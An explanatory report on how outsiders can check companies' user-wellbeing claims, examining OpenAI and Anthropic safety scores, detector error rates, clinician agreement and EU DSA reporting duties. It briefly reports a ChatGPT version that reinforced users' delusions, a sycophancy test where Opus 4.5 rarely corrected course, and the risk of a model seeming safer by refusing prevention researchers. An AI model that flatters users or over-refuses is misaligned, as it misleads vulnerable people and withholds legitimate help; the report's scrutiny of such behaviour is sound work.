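# Company claims about user wellbeing and how outsiders can verify them

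## What companies claim and what it would take to check it

A wellbeing claim is a company's public statement that a product feature or a model's behaviour protects or helps its users. Social media companies have made such claims since the late 2010s, usually about wellbeing features such as break reminders, daily time limits, parental controls and prompts to call a crisis line. AI chatbot companies now make them too, often about how the chatbot will reply to a person in distress. An outsider is anyone the company neither employs nor pays, including researchers, journalists, campaign groups, regulators, courts and users. How hard a claim is for outsiders to check depends a good deal on what the company has claimed, as three examples show.

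*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the chatbot's safeguards for users in distress. The company trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions for suicide or self-harm, to show local helplines, and to steer people towards emergency services, professionals or someone they trust. ChatGPT may also suggest a break after long use. Trusted Contact is an optional alert for adults. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that looks serious, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. If they also think it is serious, the contact gets a brief message that self-harm came up, with no transcript. OpenAI promises human review before every alert and aims to finish it in under an hour.

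*Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024) makes a broader promise. Meta, which owns Instagram, wants to reassure parents "that teens are having safe experiences". Meta automatically puts teenagers into these accounts, which are private by default, accept messages only from people the teenager follows or already knows on the app, and use the strictest filter for sensitive content. The app reminds teenagers to leave after 60 minutes of use each day and silences notifications from 10 pm to 7 am. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen any of these settings.

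Keenan (2023) announced in *New features for teens and families on TikTok* that every account belonging to a user under 18 would get a 60-minute daily limit, and TikTok still describes that default in its guide for parents. However, teenagers can enter a passcode to keep watching after they reach the limit, or they can opt out of the default. If they opt out and spend more than 100 minutes on TikTok in a day, the app prompts them to set their own limit.

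### Four types of claim

Each of these announcements mixes claims that need different kinds of evidence. A *function claim* is that a feature exists and works as the company describes. A *rate claim* is a figure for how often the product behaves in a particular way. A *prevalence claim* is a figure for the share of users or messages that show a problem, such as signs of suicidal intent. A *benefit claim* is that the feature improves users' lives.

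Function claims are the easiest to check. A researcher can open a test account, often posing as a teenager, wait an hour and see whether the reminder appears. Outside testers did roughly this with Instagram's teen safety tools and reported in 2025 that many of them did not work as Meta described. Checking is harder when companies change their claims or leave old ones online. Meta at first required teenagers to verify their age if they tried to use an account with an adult birthday. In March 2025 it edited the original announcement to say that it was dropping the measure because it "didn't work as well as we'd hoped" and had locked out some parents who shared devices with their children. The questions and answers on an Instagram feature page still describe the worldwide launch as a future event, though Meta completed it in June 2025. Testers therefore have to record which version of the promise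 applied, on which date and in which country. Some functions can't be tested from outside at all. For example, a test account can't show whether a reviewer at OpenAI always assesses a flagged conversation, because nobody outside the company can watch the review.

Checking a rate claim takes more: a written standard for a good reply, a set of conversations, graders who apply the standard, and the counts. The standard is often the weak point. Meta's help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* tells parents that the company's assistant will not engage with teenagers on suicide and will point them to help. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) says the same assistant should acknowledge the teenager's feelings and not shut the conversation down too abruptly. A warm reply with a follow-up question might meet the second description but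 not the first. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published a protocol for such conversations that calls for empathy and referral to trained people. A tester can count referrals, but someone has to judge empathy. It then matters how often two expert judges give the same verdict on the same reply, which researchers call inter-rater agreement.

The choice of test conversations matters just as much. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk. The rate was 86% in longer conversations and 91% when the model had to continue real conversations that older Claude models had begun. A company could quote only the highest of these figures and still be telling the truth about how often its model responds well. Anthropic also ran these tests without the standing instructions that Claude receives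 in the product, so none of these figures is exactly the rate users would see.

Companies sometimes report an improvement without giving the underlying rate. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses "improved by 50%" in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in conversations about harming others, but it gives no starting rates. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. If the gain is relative, the older version gave the intended reply at most two-thirds of the time, because no rate can pass 100%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the maximum is half. If it meant that failures fell by half, the figure sets no limit on the earlier rate. The test cases were deliberately hard, so a low starting rate would not be alarming. But readers cannot work out from these percentages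 how often ChatGPT now gets such conversations wrong.

Prevalence claims require a reliable way to detect the problem and a known number of users. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, psychosis or emotional reliance on the chatbot. More often, a company just calls the problem rare. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At that scale, a problem that affects one user in ten thousand would affect more than 90,000 people a week.

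When a problem is rare, even a small error rate can also distort estimates of how common it is. Suppose that 1,000 users in a million show signs of suicidal intent, and that a detector catches 900 of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 9,990 people in error, and the company will estimate a prevalence of about 1.1% when the true figure is 0.1%. An outsider who sees the estimate without the detector's error rates has little basis for judging its accuracy.

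Evidence for a benefit claim has to be a comparison, ideally an experiment that offers the feature to some users at random, withholds it from others and measures something users care about, such as sleep or mood. The result is an average effect across everyone offered the feature, including those who ignore it or switch it off. Companies seldom publish such evidence. Keenan did cite a test in which an earlier prompt, encouraging teenagers to turn on screen-time management, raised the use of TikTok's screen-time tools by 234%. That could be a rise from 1% of teenagers to a little over 3%, and it doesn't show whether any of them watched less or felt better. In TikTok's own experiment on the time limit, which came out in litigation, daily use fell by about a minute and a half. Keenan acknowledged that experts have no agreed position on how much screen time is too much, or on the impact of screen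 time more broadly.

Proving one type of claim does not prove the next. A break reminder can appear on time in every account and change nothing because people swipe it away. A Trusted Contact alert can go out exactly as OpenAI describes while the detector behind it misses most of the people at risk. Even if the detector missed nobody, the alerts might not help, since the contact may not see the message in time or may handle the call badly, and some users who know that an alert is possible may say less to begin with. A fall in prevalence after a launch does not prove benefit either, because the mix of users or the detector may have changed. A feature can also fail a strict test of function and still do some good, as a content filter might if it lets through one in ten of the posts it should block.

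### What the chatbot makers offer

Chatbot companies have mostly announced features so far, and they differ most in how they treat minors. Anthropic allows only adults. According to its *Age assurance on Claude*, it disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor and restores them if the user passes a check by Yoti, an outside verification firm, with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI built a version for teenagers, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). That version depends on software that estimates a user's age, and *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the software's rollout. Google lets parents give even children under 13 access to its chatbot, Gemini, but warns parents that its filters for minors are "not perfect".

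In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri and Wang (2025) promised parents new controls over Meta's AI characters, the personas it offers alongside its general assistant. Three months later, Meta announced that it would block teenagers from using the characters at all until a new version was ready.

Character.AI, an app for talking to AI personas, closed its main function, open-ended chat, to minors. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would do this by 25 November of that year, and Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the ban as in force. It is less clear who will be responsible for the ban after the platform is sold. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named the winning bidder in a bankruptcy auction, and its chief executive described the new owner as committed to the same safety standards. That promise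 depends on the new owner's future conduct, so outsiders can check it only by testing the app again after the sale.

For adults, the features mostly leave the decision to the user. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes quiet hours and break reminders, which are optional and which the user can dismiss. Google's *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) concentrates on crisis support in Gemini. The break reminders in Google's *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* are a YouTube feature.

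| Product | Parents and trusted contacts | Breaks, time limits and crisis prompts | Age checks and rules for under-18s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI lets parents set quiet hours and sends them alerts in some high-risk situations; with OpenAI's Trusted Contact, adults can name someone to alert | Break reminders for teenagers; occasional break suggestions after long use; local helplines | Age prediction moves suspected minors into ChatGPT for Teens, which rules out romantic language and encouragement of emotional dependence |
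| Claude | Adults only, so no teen accounts to supervise | Anthropic offers optional quiet hours and break reminders; Anthropic shows a banner with crisis lines | Anthropic requires suspected minors to verify their age |
| Gemini | Google lets parents turn Gemini on or off for under-13s | Jones Bell and Richardson describe a one-touch link to crisis lines | Extra filters for minors, including one against claiming to be a person |
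| Meta AI | Meta shows supervising parents the week's topics but not the messages; Meta alerts them to signs of suicide or self-harm risk after human review | Mosseri and Wang describe daily app limits that parents can set as low as 15 minutes | No AI characters for under-18s; age prediction catches some who claim to be adults |
| Character.AI | eSafety describes reports to parents on activity and time spent | eSafety lists a two-hour daily limit for teenagers | No open-ended chat for under-18s; Fortune reported a new age-assurance system |

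### What only the company can see

An outsider with a test account can confirm perhaps half of that table. The company can check much more. Its logs can record what users typed, what the chatbot replied, whether a reminder appeared and how quickly the user dismissed it. It can also turn a feature on for a random half of its users and compare the two halves, which no outsider can do at that scale without the company's help.

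A company knows its user numbers, and without them a count means little. Meta reported that it made over 19,000 referrals to emergency services in 2025 about people on Facebook and Instagram who might be at risk of suicide. Whether that is many or few depends on how many people were at risk and on what the responders found.

Changes in model versions also make outside checks difficult. Some of OpenAI's test results from May 2026 concern GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT. The default may well have changed by the time an outside team has written its test conversations, collected and graded the replies, and published. The company can then reply, perhaps correctly, that the problem was limited to an old model. It can check by rerunning the test on both versions, which outsiders often cannot do.

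The company's own data is also incomplete, because it covers only what the company has chosen to record. Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of wellbeing policy, said in Engadget's *How to use Claude's Reflect dashboard* that the company had no internal system for measuring time spent on Claude when it began work on its usage dashboard. A company's logs don't show what happens outside its app, such as whether a teenager who hit the limit went to bed or opened a rival app, or whether someone who saw the helpline number called it. Outsiders can sometimes answer such questions better than the company, by asking people or by measuring use across the whole phone.

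### Why incentives matter

The company also decides how much of its evidence to publish, and it has reasons to prefer some numbers to others. Social media companies sell advertising, so a time limit that cut use sharply would cost them money. Chatbot companies face lawsuits. OpenAI disclosed in February 2026 that a court had combined a number of mental-health cases about ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* noted that Google's crisis-support update came a month after the family of a man who had died in Florida sued over his use of Gemini. Google's post does not mention the suit. A lawsuit is a good reason to fix a product, so these pressures don't make the features insincere, but the people who write such announcements know that judges and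 legislators may read them too.

A company's publications can give a skewed picture without anyone lying. If a team tracks ten measures of safe behaviour, and three improve while seven stay flat, a post about only those three would be accurate, and the team may sincerely think they matter most. Reports of expert consultation can mislead in a similar way. Meta reported that more than 75 clinicians had reviewed its assistant's replies to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm, but it did not report what share of the replies they judged appropriate. Readers can therefore see how much effort went into the review, but not how well the assistant did.

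By the same reasoning, disclosures that embarrass a company deserve extra weight, because a company would not choose them for marketing. Meta's admission about its failed age check is one example. Another comes from Anthropic, which tested Opus 4.5 for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When asked to take over a broad set of older conversations, the model corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time.

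### The Digital Services Act

The law can sometimes require companies to publish information they would rather withhold. The most developed law of this kind is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which places the heaviest duties on the largest online services. These are platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, and that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has designated as very large. Instagram and TikTok are both on the list. Very large services must assess and reduce systemic risks, which include harm to minors and to people's mental wellbeing. They must also pay for independent audits and give researchers approved by a national regulator access to some of their non-public data. The Commission enforces these special duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.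 National regulators supervise smaller services and share some of the work on the large ones. The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and the law's categories fit social networks better than chatbots.

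## The company's own measurements

Much of the evidence about chatbots so far comes from what the companies have chosen to publish about themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a blog post published on 27 October 2025 about an update to ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, gives the most detailed figures. It reports as its main result that replies falling short of OpenAI's desired behaviour were down by 65% to 80%. On the same day, OpenAI published test scores for the update in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system card is a developer's description of a model's safety tests and their results.

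### How OpenAI produced the figures

OpenAI begins with written standards, which it calls taxonomies. One covers psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, another covers suicide and self-harm, and a third covers emotional reliance on the chatbot. Each describes what such conversations look like and which replies are ideal or undesired, so an *undesired response* is one that breaks the company's own standard. The post includes two sample replies that OpenAI considers good, but not the taxonomies.

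The company then measured ChatGPT against these standards in three ways. It used live traffic to estimate how many users show signs of each problem and how often the chatbot's replies failed to meet the standards. It ran the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area and had other AI models grade the replies. It also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 replies from the new model and older ones.

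| Measure | Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users who show signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages that show signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Cut in undesired responses in live traffic, compared with the August 2025 version of GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Cut in undesired responses as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% (n=677) | 52% (n=630) | 42% (n=507) |
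| Replies that automated graders accepted, August version to October version | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians came from a network of nearly 300 that OpenAI had assembled. More than 170 worked on this project, and their tasks included writing ideal replies and rating the model's. OpenAI does not report whether the same people did both, or whether the raters knew which model had written each reply.

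### Counting rare events

Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million people a week. Of that audience, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* described the self-harm and attachment groups as "millions of people". Adding the two groups gives about 2.4 million, but the real total must be lower because some users show both kinds of sign.

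The figures for users and messages don't always measure the same thing. For suicide, the 0.15% of users are those with *explicit* indicators of planning or intent, while the 0.05% of messages also include implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. So a reader can't combine the two to work out how many such messages a typical person at risk sends.

OpenAI warns that all these estimates may change materially and gives the reason in a footnote. The company faces a trade-off between precision (the share of flagged conversations that are concerning) and recall (the share of concerning conversations that the system flags). It has to accept false alarms to catch a useful share of very rare cases.

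Even a detector with a tenth of the false-alarm rate in the earlier example would distort the count. At a prevalence of 0.07%, 700 people in a million have signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose, again with invented error rates, that a detector has 90% sensitivity (recall) and 99.9% specificity, meaning it correctly clears 999 of every 1,000 people without such signs. It finds 630 of the 700 and wrongly flags about 999 others, so only 39% of the roughly 1,629 people flagged are true cases. If the company simply counted flags, it would report a prevalence of 0.16%, more than double the true figure.

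A company that knows its detector's error rates can correct for them. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of people flagged, then divides by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate:

(0.163% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) ≈ 0.07%

The estimate depends heavily on the detector's specificity. The same 1,629 flags would give an estimate of 0.13% if the company believed the specificity was 99.95%, and 0.01% if it believed it was 99.85%. To measure specificity that precisely, someone would have to read tens of thousands of ordinary conversations and judge nearly all of them correctly. OpenAI does not publish its detector's error rates or say whether it corrected the 0.07% for them. The 0.07% figure is good evidence that the problem affects a small fraction of users, but it could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

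The live-traffic figures for undesired responses can cover only the conversations that the company's detector flags. If the detector and the chatbot miss the same indirect hints of suicidal intent, some of the chatbot's worst replies will not be counted.

### What the percentage cuts leave out

The 65% and 80% figures are reductions in the rate of undesired responses in real use, so they are closer to what users care about than any test score. But, as with the improvements it announced in May 2026, OpenAI gave no starting rate. If a million messages a week showed signs of distress, a 65% cut would leave 70,000 undesired responses a week from a starting rate of 20%, but only 3,500 from a starting rate of 1%. The suicide figure also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the new model, so the model may not account for the whole improvement.

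The automated scores include starting rates, but OpenAI says in the addendum that it built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and that error rates do not represent average traffic. The August model's 27% therefore doesn't mean that it mishandled 73% of real conversations about psychosis. The selection probably also exaggerates the improvement, because a test made from one model's failures will favour any later model that fails in different places, and it won't contain the new model's characteristic mistakes.

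It is also unclear what the graders measured. The blog post describes the scores as compliance with "desired behaviors", which sounds like a high standard. The addendum describes them as measuring whether the model avoided output that OpenAI's policies disallow, a standard that a dull or unhelpful reply could meet. Both documents report the same scores for psychosis and emotional reliance, so the graders seem to have used the lower standard. For suicide and self-harm, the post reports a rise from 77% to 91%, while the addendum reports rises from 87% to 93% for conversations about intent and from 81% to 89% for requests for instructions. OpenAI does not explain the difference.

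The clinicians' ratings are a useful check on the automated graders, but the clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, an older model, whereas the graders compared it with the August version of GPT-5. The results are hard to reconcile. The graders failed the October model on 8% of the hard mental-health conversations. The clinicians found that its rate of undesired responses was 61% of GPT-4o's. If both groups had judged the same conversations in the same way, GPT-4o would have failed on only about 13%, compared with 73% for the August GPT-5. Failures would then have become more than five times as common when OpenAI moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The same calculation for emotional reliance gives about 5% for GPT-4o and 50% for the August model.

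That is possible, but it seems more likely that the clinicians saw different conversations or were stricter. AI graders tend to rate mental-health answers more generously than clinicians do and miss safety problems that clinicians notice. OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing the clinicians' actual failure rates or by having the clinicians rate the August model too.

Without those rates, it's also hard to judge how reliable the clinicians' result is. If each model wrote half of the 677 mental-health replies, a fall in undesired responses from 40% to 24% would be far too large to attribute to chance. A fall from 10% to 6% is also a cut of about 39%, but it would be borderline statistically significant.

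### When clinicians disagree

OpenAI reports that its experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, and calls their reliability "fair". Two people who tossed coins would agree half the time, so researchers often use a measure called Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

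A kappa of 0 means that the raters did no better than chance, and 1 means that they always agreed.

At 74% agreement, the middle of OpenAI's range, kappa depends on how many replies the clinicians approve. If each approves half, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.48. If each approves 80%, chance agreement rises to 68%, because two clinicians approving at random at that rate would both approve 64% of replies and both reject 4%. Kappa is then only about 0.19. A kappa of 0.48 would suggest that the clinicians broadly shared a standard, while 0.19 would suggest that they agreed mainly because most replies were unobjectionable and often disagreed on the difficult ones. OpenAI doesn't publish the share of replies approved, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

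Disagreement between clinicians can make a model's improvement look smaller than it was. Suppose every reply has a correct verdict and each clinician gets it wrong 15% of the time, at random. Two clinicians would then agree on about 74% of replies, as OpenAI's did. If the true rate of undesired responses fell from 40% to 10%, a cut of 75%, these clinicians would report a fall from 43% to 22%, a cut of only 49%. So the model may have improved on GPT-4o by more than the published 39% to 52%, and random error may explain part of the gap between the clinicians and the automated graders.

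That argument works only if there is a correct verdict. Some clinicians may disagree about what good care is, for example how soon to mention a helpline. In that case, a score of 97% means the replies follow OpenAI's rules, but some competent clinicians would still object to a fair number of them.

### The scores since October 2025

OpenAI has kept publishing wellbeing scores, and the later ones show how unstable such figures can be. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published sixteen days after the October post, rescored the August and October models alongside two new ones. The August model's score for emotional reliance rose from 51% to 69%, without explanation. In October, the update had appeared to raise the score on conversations about self-harm intent from 87% to 93%, but in November both versions scored 89%.

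The new default model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did worse than its predecessor on two of the measures that OpenAI had just introduced. Its mental-health score fell from 94.4% to 88.3% and its emotional-reliance score from 98.6% to 94.5%. OpenAI called each of these a slight regression. In its October headline, it had instead reported cuts in bad replies. Counted that way, failures roughly doubled for mental health and almost quadrupled for emotional reliance. Both descriptions are accurate, so a company can choose whichever makes the change look better.

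Before launch, OpenAI also tried the new models on live traffic using A/B tests, which give different groups of users different models. The results differed somewhat from those on the test conversations. GPT-5.1 Instant seemed slightly better than its predecessor on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the slower reasoning model, was better than its predecessor on emotional reliance with high confidence, though it had done slightly worse on the hard test conversations. OpenAI explains that the two methods measure different things. The test conversations are close to a worst case because most are very long and the company seeds them with bad replies from older models. Small changes in the test scores are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use. The live figures aren't a full substitute, because undesired responses are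 so rare that a small A/B test has, in OpenAI's words, "wide error bars".

The November scores also show that the October improvement was narrow. The updated default model scored 94% on mental health, but GPT-5 Thinking scored 47%, and the headline figures covered only the default model. By then OpenAI was moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which should have protected many people who had chosen GPT-5 Thinking.

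In 2026, OpenAI replaced its fixed mental-health and emotional-reliance test conversations with simulated ones (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). An AI system now plays a person in distress and reacts to what the chatbot writes. OpenAI made the change partly because models had come close to full marks on the earlier tests. The table below shows the percentage of replies from OpenAI's default models that broke no policy. The scores come from this card, the two 2025 documents and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2.

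| Default model | Fixed test: mental health | Fixed test: emotional reliance | Simulated users: mental health | Simulated users: emotional reliance | Simulated users: self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 27.3, later 25.1 | 50.7, later 68.8 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5, October 2025 | 92.6, later 94.4 | 97.6, later 98.6 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 88.3 | 94.5 | 81.8 | 97.6 | 84.2 |
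| GPT-5.2 Instant | 99.5 | 93.8 | 100 | 99.2 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | – | – | 100 | 99.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | – | 99.9 | 96.3 | 91.3 |

Scores in the same column are safest to compare when they come from the same card, because the company then ran the models through the same test at about the same time. The three columns for simulated users meet that condition. Comparisons between cards are much less reliable. For example, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 92.5% on the fixed self-harm test in the GPT-5.2 card and 83.6% in the GPT-5.5 Instant card five months later. OpenAI notes that it uses the latest version of each older model and that results vary somewhat, so either the model or the test may have changed.

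The self-harm results deserve more attention than OpenAI gave them. Replies that broke policy rose from 2.4% with GPT-5.2 Instant to 7.6% with GPT-5.3 Instant and 8.7% with GPT-5.5 Instant. On the fixed self-harm test, which OpenAI kept, the rate rose from 6.4% to 11.6% and then 12.2%. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant mainly with the model just before it and found the two largely comparable. Each release can pass that comparison while the models gradually get worse. OpenAI does not report whether the change since GPT-5.2 is statistically significant. It saw no increase in undesired responses when it tried GPT-5.5 Instant on live users, and said it would investigate why this result disagreed with the tests.

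Ten days after that card, OpenAI announced that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant had improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that ran across several conversations. The gain came from short notes that carry safety information from one conversation to the next. Both results may be right, because the card's scores are for the model without the product's other safeguards, which include these notes. So the model may have become slightly worse while the product became better, and an outsider who reads only one of the two documents would be misled.

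The new tests are also scored differently. The fixed tests grade only the last reply in a conversation, whereas the simulated ones report the share of all the chatbot's replies that comply. If every simulated conversation had ten replies, a failure rate of 8.7% could mean that every reply failed in 8.7% of conversations, or that a single reply failed in 87% of them. The published score doesn't distinguish between these cases, which would be very different for a person in crisis.

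OpenAI has made some progress on the absolute rates missing from the October post. *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers the reasoning model from the same family, describes how the company takes recent conversations with identifying details removed, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and labels the results automatically. OpenAI estimated, for example, that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns might break its harassment policy before other safeguards acted. A reader can multiply that rate by the amount of use to estimate the number of such turns. The method is still experimental. When OpenAI applied it to an older model whose real replies it already had, the estimates did not match the real rates, and the company acknowledges that the biases are sometimes significant. Rewriting only the last reply would also miss harm that builds up as the chatbot responds to its own earlier mistakes.

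The more recent cards cover more but are no easier to compare with the old ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) renames the company's main measure the "safe completion rate" and warns readers not to compare the results directly with scores that appear only in earlier cards. It adds tests in which no single message reveals the user's intent, and six categories of tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance, eating disorders and self-harm. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison model, in all six. OpenAI ran the under-18 tests with its protections for teenagers switched on, but ran its main safety tests on the model alone.

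Almost all of these tests check whether the chatbot broke a rule. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi objected that this leaves out what he cares about most, whether the reply helps or harms the user. OpenAI partly addressed this objection in September 2026 with the test presented in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). More than 80 licensed experts helped develop the test, which covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. It is open, so outsiders can run it on any model they have access to and see what counts as a good answer. It appears in the contents of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from late October, next to the simulated conversations and the under-18 tests. If OpenAI keeps the benchmark unchanged, it could become the first of these measures that outsiders can follow over several years.

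Anthropic also includes wellbeing tests in its system cards. A card from June 2026 lists separate evaluations for suicide and self-harm and for disordered eating. The company writes its own single-message tests and divides them into clearly dangerous, harmless and ambiguous requests. It can therefore see whether a model has become safer only by refusing to discuss suicide at all, even with a researcher working on prevention.

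In its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that the models had got worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. It had largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives in Anthropic's app. People who use the same model through another company's app may not get that fix. In July 2026, Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 on wellbeing. In September, results for Mythos 5.1 were mixed compared with Mythos 5, and Anthropic again found that the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests in the app. Most of these comparisons are with the previous model, so they could hide a slow decline like OpenAI's.

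Jones Bell and Richardson describe training goals for Gemini alongside the crisis support. With minors, for example, the model should avoid language that simulates intimacy. Outsiders can test whether Gemini behaves as described, but they can't use the descriptions to track whether it is improving.

The three companies use different conversations and grading rules, so a 95% from one and a 90% from another don't show whose chatbot is safer. Comparing them requires putting all the models through one test, as the research group Transluce did in August 2026. It found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis.

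### The argument over regular figures

On 14 October 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released its figures, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental-health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, responded in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. He wrote that if the company really believed it was ready, "it should prove it".

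Adler thinks that OpenAI wants its products to be safe, but he demands proof because of its record. Earlier that year, the company had released and then withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions. It later admitted that it had not tested that version for sycophancy, although Adler estimates that such a test costs less than $10 in computing power. A company can sincerely want its product to be safe without knowing whether it is, so even sincere assurances are weak evidence. Adler asked for regular public reports on mental-health risks, perhaps quarterly, and pointed out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish reports on other kinds of safety data.

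He called the October figures a small step and criticised OpenAI for leaving out historical comparisons. The criticism is only partly right, because the post did compare the chatbot's replies before and after the update. But it gave no earlier estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal intent or psychosis, so outsiders could not tell whether those numbers were rising or falling.

Raicu quotes a more general point that Adler had already made elsewhere, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. The record since then partly supports him. OpenAI's blog posts have mostly announced improvements, but both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported declines in their system cards, which makes the cards better evidence than the announcements.

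A week after the October post, three former US consumer-protection officials published a longer critique through Georgetown Law (2025). They objected that OpenAI had not explained its choice of categories, the standards behind its definitions or its method for finding problematic conversations. The first complaint is a little unfair, because OpenAI did give a reason for starting with psychosis and mania: it described them as relatively common and very intense emergencies. But it gave no reason for leaving out substance abuse, the officials' example. The other two complaints are sound, because without the taxonomies, another team of clinicians can't check whether they would have marked the same replies as undesired.

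The officials also asked how independent OpenAI's clinicians were, and whether they could influence the company when their advice conflicted with making money. The officials suspected that the clinicians had only evaluated the model after training. OpenAI's list of the clinicians' tasks includes writing ideal replies, which suggests that some were involved earlier. That would make them more influential but less independent, because people who helped define a good reply are not ideal judges of whether the model gives one.

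Georgetown Law called for real-time safety data, consistent criteria, long-term measurements, independent audits, public incident logs and summary statistics on complaints. The incident logs and complaint statistics could provide evidence of what happened to users afterwards, which the October figures lack.

OpenAI explained its caution in the post. The conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the results a lot. The company also expects to keep revising its taxonomies and tools, and its users' behaviour will change, so later figures "may not be directly comparable to past ones". These difficulties count heavily against real-time data. If a pre-launch A/B test is too small to show whether a model has become better or worse on self-harm, daily figures for a rare failure would mostly be noise. Adler's quarterly reports would suffer less from this, because each could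 draw on three months of conversations.

Publishing often is not much of an obstacle either. OpenAI published system cards or updates to them on 3 September, 7 October and 26 October 2026, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. But it publishes these when it releases models, and they mainly cover how models perform in tests. A report on users would need its own schedule, so that the company couldn't choose to publish only after a good quarter.

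Changes in method are a reason to publish more information. When OpenAI changes a test, it already runs older models through the new version, so the scores for simulated users are comparable across four models. It could do much the same for prevalence whenever it revises a taxonomy or detector, by applying the old and new versions to the same month of conversations and publishing both results, along with the detectors' error rates. Readers could then see how much of a change came from the users and how much from the measurement.

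## Reports, risk assessments and audits required by law

OpenAI published its wellbeing figures voluntarily and can stop doing so. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires each very large service to publish a transparency report, a risk assessment with a list of the measures it has taken, and an audit by an outside organisation. These rules have applied to social networks since 2023 and will apply to ChatGPT from around the start of 2027.

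### Transparency reports

A company writes and pays for its own transparency report. Article 42 of the DSA, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a very large service to publish one within two months of the date its special duties begin, and at least every six months after that. The European Commission describes the contents as data on content moderation practices. They are mostly counts, such as how many posts the company removed and how many users complained. Platforms must also list their moderators by language and give accuracy figures for automated moderation. Search engines, a category that now includes ChatGPT, don't have to provide the language breakdown, but they must publish user numbers for each EU country.

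Most wellbeing claims never come up in these reports, which cover content moderation. Break reminders and parental controls aren't moderation decisions. A chatbot's reply to someone in distress probably isn't one either, because the DSA defines content moderation as action on material that users supply.

Suppose a platform says its content filters protect teenagers from posts promoting self-harm, and its removals of such posts rise from 100,000 to 150,000 between two reports. Its detection may have improved, but users may also have posted more of this material, or the company may have widened its rule. It would help to know how many of these posts teenagers still saw, but the reporting rules don't require platforms to disclose this.

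The reports are more useful for catching false statements. If a platform tells Estonian parents that Estonian speakers review every report of bullying, but its staffing table lists no moderators for that language, at least one of the two is wrong.

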